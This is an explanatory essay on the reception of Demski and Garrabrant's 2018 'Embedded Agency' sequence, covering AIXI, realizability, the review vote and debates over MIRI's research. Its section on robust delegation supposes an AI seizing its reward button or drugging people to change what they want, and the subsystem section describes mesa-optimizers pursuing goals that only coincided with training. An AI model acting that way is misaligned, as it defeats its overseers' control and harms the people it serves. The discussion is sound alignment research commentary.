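# Reception and Criticism of the Embedded Agency Framing among Alignment Researchers

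## What the 2018 sequence said

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they act in. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. The standard mathematical theories of rational choice describe an agent that stands outside its world, receives observations from it and sends actions back. No real agent is separate from its world in this way. A robot's computer, for example, is in the same room as the objects the robot handles, and a fall, a power cut or a software update can change how the robot reasons.

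The term spread in the autumn of 2018 among researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant used it to group scattered open problems under one heading. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which had studied most of these problems for years under other names. They published the work as a sequence, the discussion site LessWrong's word for a linked series of posts, and introduced it through two cartoon characters.

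### Alexei and Emmy

"Embedded Agency" describes Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. To play well, he compares the possible sequences of button presses and picks the one with the best result. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game and nothing in it can reach his brain.

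Emmy lives in the real world and has no fixed input and output channels connecting her to it. This is the first of four differences between her and Alexei, who is playing a video game. Her action is just another fact about the world, and because she will only ever take one, she has no function she could use to compare it with the alternatives. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this also matters because human values may not be expressible in terms of a human's inputs and outputs.

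Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, let alone a model of each way it might be. Unlike Alexei, she can think about herself and change herself, so she has to worry about whether a smarter version of herself would still want what she wants now. She is also made of the same material as everything around her, and her mind has parts that can start pursuing goals of their own.

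"Embedded Agency" warns against treating the four features of Emmy, its example of an embedded agent, as separate. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts. Because the world is much larger than she is, it may contain copies of her, which would make it unclear where her outputs end.

### AIXI, the foil

"Embedded Agency" calls agents like Alexei "dualistic" because they seem to be made of different stuff from their environment. The most complete theory of such an agent is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each program gets a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, which favours simple worlds. AIXI discards the programs that disagree with what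 it has seen so far, then takes the action that leads to the most total reward, averaged over the remaining programs.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more on average under those weights, though some other agent may do better in a particular environment. But no computer can run AIXI. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", because a program could at best approach AIXI's choices, with no guarantee of when it had reached them.

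Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because it explains intelligent behaviour by making the agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about, not because it requires too much computation. MIRI's text of *Embedded World-Models* illustrates the distinction with a story in which a programmer objects that a theorist's model would be far too slow to run. The theorist answers that nobody was ever going to run it, and that it exists to explain something that also happens in programs people do run. Demski and Garrabrant agree with the theorist. They argue that an embedded agent faces some problems that are different in kind, which an approximation to AIXI that needed less computation would not address. One of these is self-knowledge, because AIXI considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, so a world containing AIXI would in general be missing from its list.

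They call AIXI "a bit of a foil", partly as a compliment. AIXI lets them feel that they understand how Alexei works, and they want a theory that does the same for Emmy. Hutter, who proposed AIXI, has since worked on its problems with embeddedness himself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state exactly the commonly asserted failures of AIXI as an embedded agent and prove that they occur.

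### A coin and three wrong hypotheses

Much of the dispute over the sequence turns on one technical assumption, and a coin is enough to explain it. Bayesian updating is the standard rule for learning from evidence. The agent begins with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each, called the prior. When evidence *e* arrives, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis *h* by the probability that *h* gave to *e*, and rescales so that everything again adds up to one:

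P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e)

Realizability is the assumption that the truth is somewhere on the list.

Suppose an agent has three hypotheses about a coin: it lands heads a quarter of the time, three quarters of the time, or always. The agent gives each a probability of one third. The coin is actually fair, so all three are false. The first toss is heads, and the probabilities change to 12.5%, 37.5% and 50%. The second toss is tails, which rules out the third hypothesis and leaves the other two at 50% each.

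The agent's beliefs now depend only on the lead of heads over tails. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the three-quarters hypothesis by three, and every tail divides them by three, so a lead of three heads means odds of 27 to 1. But with a fair coin, the lead keeps crossing zero and swings ever wider. The agent will therefore keep switching between near certainty that the coin favours heads and near certainty that it favours tails, however much data it sees. If the agent's hypotheses had included a fair coin, even at a prior probability of one in a million, it would have settled on that hypothesis.

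The agent does keep one guarantee, that it will do nearly as well as the best of its three bad predictors. The probability it gives to any run of tosses is a weighted sum over its hypotheses, so it is never less than a hypothesis's prior weight times the probability that hypothesis gave to the run. The agent's total log loss can therefore exceed that of the best hypothesis by at most log(1/prior), which for three equally weighted hypotheses is about 1.6 bits over the whole run, however long.

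MIRI's text lists problems that guarantee does not prevent when realizability fails: beliefs that oscillate forever, as with the coin; badly calibrated probabilities; and arbitrarily poor estimates of something as simple as an average. AIXI uses an enormous list of hypotheses, and can predict nearly as well as any computable predictor even in a world that is not computable. Whether it would also *act* well there is unknown, since the existing proofs about its actions assume realizability. Emmy is in the same position as the coin-watcher, because her world is too large for any hypothesis she could hold to describe it fully.

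### The four problem areas

Demski and Garrabrant sort the open questions into four areas that correspond to Emmy's four differences from Alexei.

**Decision theory** concerns how to choose when the outcome is not simply a function of the action. The sequence's best-known example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that reasons about its own source code takes $5 when it could have had $10. Another example is a card game in which Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob is rewarded for answering honestly, and he understands very well how Alice thinks.

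If Alice's policy is to show low cards, she loses nothing when she draws one, because showing it brings *p* down to zero. But Bob will then know that a hidden card is high, so she loses a full dollar whenever she draws a high card, and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, *p* stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Never showing is the better policy, even though showing a low card looks best once she has seen it, because Bob can use what he knows about her policy to infer a card she hasn't shown. A proposal called updateless decision theory gets this game right by having the agent do whatever its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. Emmy's earlier self could not foresee every situation, as the proposal requires.

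The coin example belongs to the area called **embedded world-models**, but size is only part of the difficulty. If a road crew will look at a map of their unfinished road and then build so as to prove it wrong, no one can draw an accurate map, because the map affects what the crew builds. An agent that models a world containing itself, or containing others who model it, can face the same problem. *Embedded Agency* also describes logical uncertainty, in which an agent could know the exact laws and starting state of its universe and still be unable to work out most of what follows. Textbook Bayesian theory offers little help with this because it assumes that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs.

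**Robust delegation** is the problem of making a more capable successor that still serves the original agent's goals. For example, suppose AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever it does something they like, hoping it will learn what they want. A sufficiently capable AIXI would get more reward by seizing the button. Daniel Dewey proposed having the agent score its plans with its current scoring rule, so that a plan to tamper with the rule scores poorly and the agent has no incentive to pursue it. The right rule must still be written down or learned, and an agent that learns it from people might benefit from changing what they want, for instance by giving them a drug that leaves them wanting only more of the drug.

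In a comment under the *Robust Delegation* post (2018), Garrabrant replied that building successors looks like a narrower topic than deciding or modelling only from a dualistic point of view. An embedded agent's future self is one more part of its environment, so making a trustworthy successor and keeping its own goals over time are the same task.

**Subsystem alignment** is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against it. A system that builds houses might assign the stairs to a component whose only goal is good stairs, which gives it no reason to make the house worth living in. Designers can watch for this in components they made on purpose, but "Embedded Agency" treats search as the greater concern. A search through a very large space of programs for one that performs well may select a program that is itself an optimizer, with a goal that only coincided with good performance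 during the search. "Embedded Agency" calls this accidental product a mesa-optimizer and gives the example of evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things and sometimes use contraception.

### Publication and revision

The first post appeared on 29 October 2018, the day the AI Alignment Forum, a technical discussion site built by the LessWrong team, left beta. MIRI (2018) announced that the timing was deliberate. The forum opened with three introductory sequences that together were meant to supply about one post a day. Demski and Garrabrant's instalments came every second day and ended on 8 November with *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), a short afterword on why they treat the subject as a puzzle worth solving for its own sake. The forum posts were hand-drawn slides, and MIRI's blog carried a longer text. The archive of GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative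 site for reading LessWrong, lists the collected text under 15 November with a reading time of 54 minutes. A lightly rewritten paper followed on arXiv in February 2019.

An August 2020 revision changed every version of the sequence, so today's text differs slightly from the one the first critics answered. Demski wrote most of the new material. *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* (2020) quotes his explanation that the old version often "gestured at an idea but didn't go far enough to really explain". The revision introduced the five-and-ten problem more slowly and added an argument for why an agent would know its own action, which is that a sufficiently smart agent with access to its source code can always deduce how it will behave. The text versions also gained a discussion of whether humans make the same mistake.

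Some changes were substantive. The original had called a standard statistical correction "the end of the story" for one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. The revision withdrew that claim because the correction often requires too much computation and is reliable only under realizability. A new section explained why testing cannot settle whether an unreadable program is safe. Among programs of a given length that print 1 for a while and eventually print 0, the longest wait before the 0 grows with program length faster than any computable function, so no feasible number of good outputs rules out a bad one in the worst case.

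The abstract of "Embedded Agency" accurately describes the paper as "an informal survey of obstacles". "Embedded Agency" proposes no solution to any of the four problems, but it reports partial results and the limits of each. A typical example is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from, say, the best 1% of a set of options that people already trust, which limits the damage from a faulty measure of success. But somebody has to supply the trusted set, and a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep the restriction when it rewrites itself or builds a successor.

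## How readers received it, and its first place in the 2018 LessWrong vote

Most readers who wrote about the sequence liked it, especially its explanation of the subject. Several people commented on *Embedded Agents* (2018), the opening post with Alexei and Emmy, that they finally understood what MIRI's researchers were doing. One called the post the "friendliest explanation" of MIRI's research agenda in existence. These comments appear on the Alignment Forum, so they probably came from people who already followed the field, and their praise also implied criticism of MIRI's earlier writing. One reader of the collected text, who had previously objected to MIRI's views on knowledge, found far less to complain about but would still have framed some of the issues differently.

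### What they praised

The drawings and informal tone appealed to readers who could not follow MIRI's technical papers. One person recommended *Embedded Agents* for the 2018 review partly because it explained intuitions that they did not know the formal work well enough to supply themselves, and partly because so few researchers experiment with presentation. Someone researching a novel found the sequence easy to follow without any technical background. Another supporter would rather have nominated the text version, which puts all the parts in one post. The two versions have similar scores in LessWrong's running tally of reader votes. GreaterWrong lists the drawn introduction at 222 points and the full text at 209.

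Other readers valued having names for the problems. One wrote that the sequence's terms had become "a key part of my basic intellectual toolkit" and helped them explain why complicated problems in game theory are so often badly specified. Another welcomed a list of everything researchers would have to work out to understand agents "as well as we understand refrigerators". In a later thread, a defender of the sequence argued for grouping the problems together because, if they share a cause, one deep insight into how embedded reasoning works might solve many of them at once.

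That hope depends on the problems having a common cause, and one reader of the collected text doubted that ontological crises share it. An agent has an ontological crisis when it replaces its picture of the world with a better one and finds that its goals refer to things the new picture does not contain. For instance, a robot with goals about solid objects might learn a physics that has only fields. The sequence lists this under embedded world-models, but the reader pointed out that a dualistic agent could have the same trouble. The objection is sound, because Alexei could also discover that his game works quite differently from the way his goals assumed, even though he is outside the game.

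LessWrong's moderators "curated" the collected text, promoting it to the site's readers. In the curation notice, a moderator called the content important for both rationality and AI alignment, and praised the text for explaining instead of trying to persuade. The moderator especially liked the afterword, in which MIRI presents embedded agency as a place where its researchers feel confused and expect others to become confused later. The moderator also hoped to see psychologists and economists look for the basic confusions in their own subjects. A member of the LessWrong team later wrote that the bar for curation was not very high.

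### What they could not follow

One reader got two thirds of the way through the drawn version of MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* and called it "too vague". Unsure whether they had understood almost every claim, they posted long notes with their questions in bold. They asked what "calibration" meant and how anyone could define AIXI if the true world was not among its hypotheses. They also wanted the links to explanations that MIRI's longer text provides.

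The notes show that the slides left a capable reader to guess at definitions. This reader correctly derived the limit on a Bayesian agent's losses, which protects the coin-watcher with three wrong hypotheses, but could not see what it meant for the agent to "copy" a better predictor before losing more than that limit. The agent does this by shifting probability towards the better hypothesis each time that hypothesis succeeds, until their predictions are practically the same. The reader also guessed that a game lacks a "grain of truth" if it has no equilibrium without randomness. In fact, players have a grain of truth when each gives at least some probability to the strategy the others are really using, which is realizability applied to opponents. Demski expanded the post with new material on self-reference and the grain of truth, and the drawn version gained 15 slides on 10 November 2018.

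Other readers were unsure how literally to take the claim that an agent cannot hold a full model of a world that contains it. One pointed out that many fractals contain smaller exact copies of themselves, so a part can in principle represent the whole. Another commenter replied that this works only for infinite sets, whereas real computers have finite memory. A different reader asked why an agent could not use a rough sketch of itself, as people do when they imagine how a conversation will go. It could, and people evidently get by this way, but an agent that models itself only roughly has no exactly true hypothesis about the world, which is the same problem the coin-watcher has.

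A reader who was translating the sequence into Russian asked which sense of "embedded" was meant, because Russian has different words for how the integers are embedded in the real numbers and how a graphics chip is embedded in a laptop. The second sense is closer to what Demski and Garrabrant mean.

The most substantial complaint about the references came from a reader of the collected text, who was surprised that Demski and Garrabrant had not cited Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed a standard mathematical treatment of causes and counterfactuals. The reader was equally surprised that Emmy did not work from a model of causes and effects. Pearl's method uses a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. To find out what would happen if a variable were different, one deletes the arrows leading into it, sets its value directly and follows the remaining arrows forward.

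Pearl's method seems to avoid the five-and-ten problem, but it does not solve it by itself. The agent deletes whatever causes its choice, sets the choice to $10, and sees that it would receive $10, without having to reason from the fact that it will take $5. But the method needs a diagram that already marks some part of the world as the agent's choice. If the world also contains an exact copy of the agent, deleting the arrows into one choice leaves the copy's choice unchanged, although the two choices will always match. The reader was still right that the sequence should have discussed Pearl, because his method is the first solution many people would think of.

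### The 2018 Review

In January 2020 LessWrong finished its first annual review, which was meant to identify posts from 2018 that were still worth reading more than a year later. Ben Pace reported for the site's team in *2018 Review* (2020) that 59 of 430 eligible voters took part, with 75 nominated posts to judge. Half the posts received votes from 17 people or fewer.

Each voter had 500 points to raise or lower posts' scores, and each extra unit of score took more points than the last. One voter used 465 points to give −30 to "Realism about rationality", Richard Ngo's post doubting that an exact theory of agency exists. This is consistent with the first unit taking one point, the second two and so on, since the numbers from 1 to 30 add up to 465. Voters could therefore back a favourite heavily, but only by giving up influence over many other posts.

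"Embedded Agents" came first with a total score of 209, so it also led the 20 posts about AI. "The Rocket Alignment Problem", in which Eliezer Yudkowsky defends MIRI's kind of research through an imaginary conversation about rockets, was second with 183. The third-place post, also by Yudkowsky, was far behind. One voter used about 153 points to give "Embedded Agents" a score of 17, but it would have won without that vote.

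A comment under the *2018 Review* results gave separate totals for users of the Alignment Forum. They too put "Embedded Agents" first. Subtracting their scores from the overall totals shows how everyone else voted:

| Post | All voters | Alignment Forum users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded Agents | 209 | 101 | 108 |
| The Rocket Alignment Problem | 183 | 81 | 102 |
| Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization | 133 | 61 | 72 |
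| Arguments about fast takeoff | 98 | 60 | 38 |
| Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free? | 48 | 38 | 10 |

"Embedded Agents" ranks first in every column, so its win did not depend on specialists' votes. Paul Christiano's question about minimal circuits (last row), which is close to the subject of subsystem alignment, was more popular with specialists, placing tenth among Alignment Forum users but only joint 38th overall.

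The team made two technical mistakes. For the first half of the voting period, the site sorted posts from fewest nominations to most, and the posts near the top attracted 15–30% more voters. "Embedded Agents" seems to have had more nominations than those posts, so it probably received fewer votes because of the mistake. The other mistake gave voters one free unit of score whenever they voted against a post. The team corrected the ballots of the 18 people who had gone over budget as a result, and a few posts moved by one to three places. It also threw out one ballot on which a voter had used 10,000 points.

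Pace thought the ranking was accurate to within about ten places, and that the highest-ranked posts were very unlikely to have ended up much lower. A few strong votes could have reversed the order of the first two posts, which were 26 points apart, but could not have closed the 76-point gap between "Embedded Agents" and the third post.

The voters' criteria are less clear. One commenter worried that they had ranked posts by prestige instead of by truth or usefulness, citing the last-place post, "Affordance Widths", which scored −142, apparently because many people did not want its author in a "best of" collection. An author's reputation could also raise a post's score. Yudkowsky co-founded both LessWrong and MIRI, and MIRI researchers wrote five of the top ten posts about AI, so these voters were likely to favor MIRI's clearest account of itself.

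The voters were also judging only the introduction, which describes the four problem areas but leaves out nearly all the technical arguments. Nobody asked them whether researchers must solve these problems to build safe AI. A voter could find Emmy's situation fascinating, think it had no bearing on the machine-learning systems of the day, and still give the post a high score. The result is good evidence that people interested in the subject found "Embedded Agents" useful and memorable, but it provides very little evidence about whether the research would succeed.

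The same issue came up in *Reviewing the Review* (2020), where the LessWrong team discussed the future of the exercise. One participant opposed including alignment research from outside the Alignment Forum, because people elsewhere in the field had "very different ideas about how progress is made" and had never agreed to the forum's standards. The participant disliked the idea of a newcomer using the results to choose between jobs at, say, OpenAI and DeepMind.

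### Readers further away

The GreaterWrong copy of *Embedded Agents* lists about 80 later posts and comments that link to it, nearly all on LessWrong. Links peaked at around 20 in 2020, and there were still five in 2025 and two in the first months of 2026. Some come from new theoretical work, such as Garrabrant's "Cartesian Frames", and others from event announcements and LessWrong's FAQ. The LessWrong wiki calls the sequence by Demski and Garrabrant "canonical", though it adds that embedded agency is "not a fully formalized research agenda".

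The paper version by Demski and Garrabrant gave academic writers something more conventional to cite. A later assessment of MIRI's theoretical programme cites the paper as the most recent and comprehensive description of parts of that programme. LessWrong's readers had used the sequence in the same way, as a guide to what MIRI was trying to do. Wyeth and Hutter's proofs about AIXI are a stronger sign of academic interest, because they address the problems themselves.

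The 2018 review also led to a printed collection of 44 posts, *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, which went on sale in December 2020 as a set of five small books. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland with no regular connection to LessWrong, discusses each book in a long review, *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory* (2022), but does not mention "Embedded Agents", the essay voters had ranked first.

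He did react to closely related work. He enjoyed "The Rocket Alignment Problem" as satire. But a technical essay by Demski on logic and probability, sixth in the vote, frustrated him because it had no examples, and he felt like shouting, "Does it Work? Can you test it?" He also kept running into terms he was apparently supposed to know. When he asked the economist Robin Hanson what a "Hansonian death trap" was, Hanson replied that he had never heard of it. "Embedded Agents" uses a video game as an example and has hardly any jargon, so it avoids both faults better than most of the collection. That probably explains much of its success with general readers.

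Gasarch's other complaint applies to the sequence more directly. About a third of the book on alignment is a debate over Christiano's proposal for training AI systems in stages, and Gasarch wanted the debaters to try it. LessWrong users told him that AI was not yet good enough. He then asked how long people should argue about whether an approach will work before anyone can test it. He answered that such arguments are worthwhile if they produce interesting results along the way, as quantum computing research has, but he had not seen any in the debate over Christiano's proposal.

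## Wei Dai's question: how would the work help to align AI?

In a comment on the opening post, Wei Dai, who had proposed the original version of updateless decision theory, asked Garrabrant how embedded agency fits into the wider problem of making AI safe. Specifically, Wei Dai wanted to know what percentage of the alignment problem embedded agency represents and what the other big parts are.

### Garrabrant's answer

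Garrabrant replied that embedded agency was mostly a new way of presenting agent foundations, MIRI's existing theoretical research. MIRI used to present that research as a list of things it wished it understood about aligning AI. The sequence presents nearly the same list as the unexplained parts of a single mystery about the universe. Garrabrant said the lists were so similar because the people who first wrote down the problems had found them by looking for unsolved mysteries related to AI.

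His answer therefore applies to MIRI's whole theoretical programme. MIRI (2018) called the sequence its "new core introductory resource" on agent foundations and, in its review of the year, described it as the programme's biggest publication.

Garrabrant then compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. The engineers start with a plan for a safe system, look for ways it would fail and try to fix those flaws. His team starts from what it already understands and keeps adding to it, hoping the original problem will eventually look easier.

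He borrowed an illustration from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Garrabrant had given Hubinger the puzzle of finding rules that let a fixed number of simple robots explore any maze. Nearby robots can communicate, but each has only a fixed number of internal states, so none can store the map of a large enough maze.

In the story, Hubinger proposes a solution, searches for a maze that would defeat it, repairs the solution and tries again. Garrabrant proves everything he can about the robots until one of his results is a solution. For example, he might begin with a single robot in a long, featureless corridor. It must eventually return to a state it has been in before, and from then on it will repeat itself until its surroundings change. This result rules out many bad plans for exploring mazes, though it does not provide a good one. Garrabrant added that the story did not quite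 capture how he works.

Both methods of solving the maze puzzle end in a proof that the robots can explore every maze, and anyone can check whether a proof does that. But nobody has an equally exact statement of what it would mean to align an AI, so a researcher who reasons forward could prove true and interesting theorems for decades without getting closer to that goal.

Garrabrant also said that agent foundations is more likely to help if advanced AI is a long way off. It is meant to start a long process of working things out, and he expected it to stay useful even if the field changed a great deal in the meantime.

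He never gave the percentage. As leader of the agent foundations team, he worried that people would read any comment about how much of each approach the field needs as an official defence of his own research. He said he was trying to find the other big parts of the problem. Without knowing those parts, nobody can say what share of the problem embedded agency makes up. His answer was honest, but it would not help a donor decide whether to fund the work.

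### Curiosity and deconfusion

Demski and Garrabrant had deliberately left the case for usefulness out of the sequence. In the afterword, "Embedded Curiosities", they explain that the arguments over which insights AI needs are long, and that discussing usefulness encourages readers to connect each puzzle to a particular disaster. They reject this reading in the text on MIRI's site, where they say they do not imagine that a future AI will cause trouble by being "too Bayesian", and certainly do not expect anyone to write one in second-order logic, a formal language used in the foundations of mathematics.

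Demski and Garrabrant have the more general concern that something is wrong with the usual ideas about agency, because they stop working once the agent is part of its world. Developers who still rely on these ideas when they build very powerful systems will be in a bad position. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect developers to correct the ideas along the way, because developers could succeed in building such systems without understanding them, just as evolution produced human brains by brute-force search.

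They think curiosity improves the research, though it is not their ultimate reason for doing it. People who ask only what will be useful are tempted to build on any shaky assumption that leads to a firm conclusion, while curious people are more likely to check the assumption.

Two weeks later, MIRI's executive director, Soares (2018), gave the rationale missing from the afterword. He wrote in *2018 Update* that MIRI's aim was "deconfusion", or making it possible to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, told him that MIRI's efforts would seem "mostly inane" without this concept.

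Soares uses infinity as an example. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to show that eight equals zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but by 20 Soares no longer was, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out. In Cantor's theory, two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off. Adding eight objects to an endless list doesn't change its size, because everything already on the list can move down eight places. Subtraction fails because removing infinitely many things from an infinite collection can leave none, eight or infinitely many. Soares needed no special talent to learn this, and he hopes that AI developers could gain a clearer understanding of alignment just as easily.

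Soares also could not say exactly what it means for a system to reason about the real world, though some dangers seem to arise only when a system does so. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat the world's best players at chess and Go, reasoned only about a board. Reasoning about the world cannot require a correct description of it, because ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well about the world while believing that spirits filled the forest. He could not explain why their thoughts count as a small model of reality when a chessboard does not. He argues that until someone can answer questions like this, nobody can even state the alignment problem precisely.

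Soares's best example of progress is logical induction, a method MIRI published in 2016 for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to do this. Soares admits that machine-learning researchers do not use logical induction, and says they are not supposed to. He values it because it made a confusing question a little less confusing.

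### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky made the same case through fiction in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue on MIRI's site that was the runner-up in the 2018 vote. It is set in a world that has aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newton's mechanics. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket aimed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso thinks pilots can point the rocket at the Moon and steer as they go.

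Beth's institute is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball on a perfectly round Earth with no air so that it circles the planet forever. She calls this the "tiling positions" problem. Alfonso objects that nobody will fire a spaceplane out of a cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She thinks the chance of a successful landing is currently about zero, so she isn't trying to raise it from 99% to 100%.

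Readers know the fact Beth is missing, that the cannonball stays up if gravity bends its path exactly as fast as the ground curves away. This happens when *v*²/*R* = *g*, where *v* is the cannonball's speed, *R* is the Earth's radius and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so *v* = √(*gR*), or about 7.9 kilometres per second. Beth's other project, adding up ever smaller vectors, is calculus. MIRI's counterpart to the cannonball problem is "tiling agents", the problem of when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the properties its makers care about.

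The analogy explains well how research on an unrealistic problem can matter. It is weak evidence that MIRI's research is of this kind, because Yudkowsky chose a world in which the missing theory exists and Beth is looking in the right place. Real researchers do not know that in advance. Even Beth says that solving the cannonball problem might teach them something fundamental, "Or maybe not!" Johannes Kepler was also doing basic research into how the heavens work when, in 1596, he wrongly tried to explain the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids inside one another.

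Several readers raised similar objections. One felt that the framing favoured MIRI, and that working out what each part of the story stood for took more effort than reading a direct argument would have. Another thought that engineers could work out a rough theory of orbits after their first craft missed the Moon. A defender replied that basic research cannot be produced so quickly on demand, but conceded that the story was meant to explain Yudkowsky's view, not to argue that it was true. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, accepts that Newton's mechanics would help but points out that a Moon landing also required solving many other problems.

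### Bensinger's defence

In 2021, someone who had followed MIRI for a decade asked whether anyone had explained concretely how agent foundations would help with alignment. They had seen only the rocket analogy and the general case for deconfusion. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, offered an explanation that he said he had just made up.

Developers build modern AI systems with gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors, rather than designing the system's reasoning themselves. The result is too complicated for them to understand. Bensinger suggested that a better theory of embedded agents could show how optimization works, so that developers could design more of the system themselves and leave less to gradient descent. This would make it easier to see what a system was trying to achieve and what it was thinking about, and to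 limit how much effort it put into each task.

This answer at least offered a route from theory to safer systems, and the person who had asked was pleased with it. But most of it depends on somebody inventing a new way to build AI that can compete with gradient descent, or on developers accepting a slower one. An academic assessment of MIRI's programme later found that the programme's supporters had been vague about how the research would help, so the assessment had to set out several versions of the case itself.

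Bensinger's main argument was that the puzzles reveal flaws in formal models of reasoning. If a model breaks when the reasoner becomes part of what it reasons about, he argued, then the model was wrong all along, and a less fragile one might clear up many other questions about alignment. He did not think the sequence's central point was that a clever AI might malfunction when it started to think about itself. He spoke as a non-researcher and warned that Garrabrant might disagree.

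Bensinger is right that a dualistic model cannot fully describe reasoning, but a theory can fail in some conditions and still be good enough for the job. Engineers landed people on the Moon using Newton's mechanics, the theory Beth was missing, even though it fails at speeds close to that of light. Bensinger's argument therefore also needs the premise that advanced AI will work in conditions where the dualistic model fails badly. Demski and Garrabrant supply this premise in their afterword, saying that the dualistic approximation is especially likely to break down as AI systems become smarter. They do not argue for it there, and much of the later dispute is about whether it is true of machine-learning systems.

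### Could anyone tell if the work was failing?

Critics of MIRI can accept Soares's claims that researchers are confused about agency and that this confusion is dangerous, yet still doubt that these puzzles are the right ones, that anyone can solve them in time, or that developers will use the solutions. Outsiders had almost nothing to check, because MIRI had no plan that could be checked one step at a time, as an engineer's can, and did not intend its results to have practical uses.

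This was a practical problem for donors. Each year a writer using the name Larks compared what AI safety organisations had produced with what they had spent. In 2017 Larks wrote that MIRI's work was hard for outsiders to judge, because it was rarely useful immediately and required considerable belief in MIRI's long-term vision. In the 2018 review, Larks praised the sequence as a very intuitive explanation, but said that little of it would be new to anyone who had worked through MIRI's earlier writing. Larks enjoyed "The Rocket Alignment Problem" but was unsure how many outsiders it would convince.

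By then MIRI had also decided to keep most new results private. Soares explained that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, much as probability theory had helped people develop machine learning. Larks had long admired MIRI's research and took this reason seriously, but pointed out that an organisation might also publish nothing because it had nothing worth publishing, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. MIRI expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. Larks suggested that large donors could read the private work and vouch for it, but knew of no such arrangement.

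A commenter elsewhere on the forum raised the objection as a forecast, guessing that the problems of embedded agency were far too deep to be solved before machine learning produced an AI as good as an average programmer. The commenter claimed no knowledge of machine learning, only some experience of how research and development usually goes. AI systems have since passed that level, and the problems are still open, as the commenter predicted.

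MIRI's argument makes failure hard to recognise. When Beth cannot solve the cannonball problem, she concludes that everyone is dangerously confused and takes her lack of progress as a reason to continue. If she does solve it, she will have made a little progress towards reaching the Moon. She could not learn from either result that cannonballs were the wrong thing to study. Soares acknowledged that outsiders would have to recognise deconfusion "mostly via abstract arguments". He wrote that MIRI's researchers had ideas about which short-term achievements would indicate progress, but he did not list them.

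The work could be partially tested in two ways. The first was whether researchers could now write down a theory where they previously had none. Logical induction passes this test, but that shows only that MIRI could solve one of its puzzles, not that the solution helps anyone align an AI. The second was whether progress was fast enough. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant took over from Soares the job of predicting MIRI's progress that year in each research area, including embedded world-models. Soares wrote that "haste is essential", since MIRI had to clear up enough of the confusion before anyone built AI as generally capable as people. The research could therefore visibly fail by missing this deadline, even if nobody could say whether it was on the right track.

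### What MIRI concluded

MIRI eventually decided that its research had been too slow, but its best-known admission of failure was about research other than agent foundations. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, agent foundations became its main focus in 2013, and a more engineering-heavy programme replaced it from 2017 to 2020. The sequence appeared during that later period, when most of MIRI's effort was already going to other work.

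Researchers in the newer programme built software to test their intuitions and looked for an alternative to gradient descent that would be easier to understand and control. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the programme to end soon. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he said that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main project. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported more mildly that there had been "less concrete progress than we expected".

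Some readers took this to mean that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations, but someone on MIRI's side replied that it was not. In the same 2020 update, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year, both about embedded agency. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between agent and environment depends on how someone chooses to divide up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a way to reason when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses, which is the coin-watcher's problem. Over the next two years, MIRI kept the agent foundations team the same size and made no effort to expand it.

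Soares did not know why the newer programme had failed. He thought MIRI might have carried it out badly, the subject might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed. Only a flawed theory would mean that the work was mistaken, and many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. His uncertainty is reasonable, because research that asks the wrong questions will be slow, just as research on a hard subject will be.

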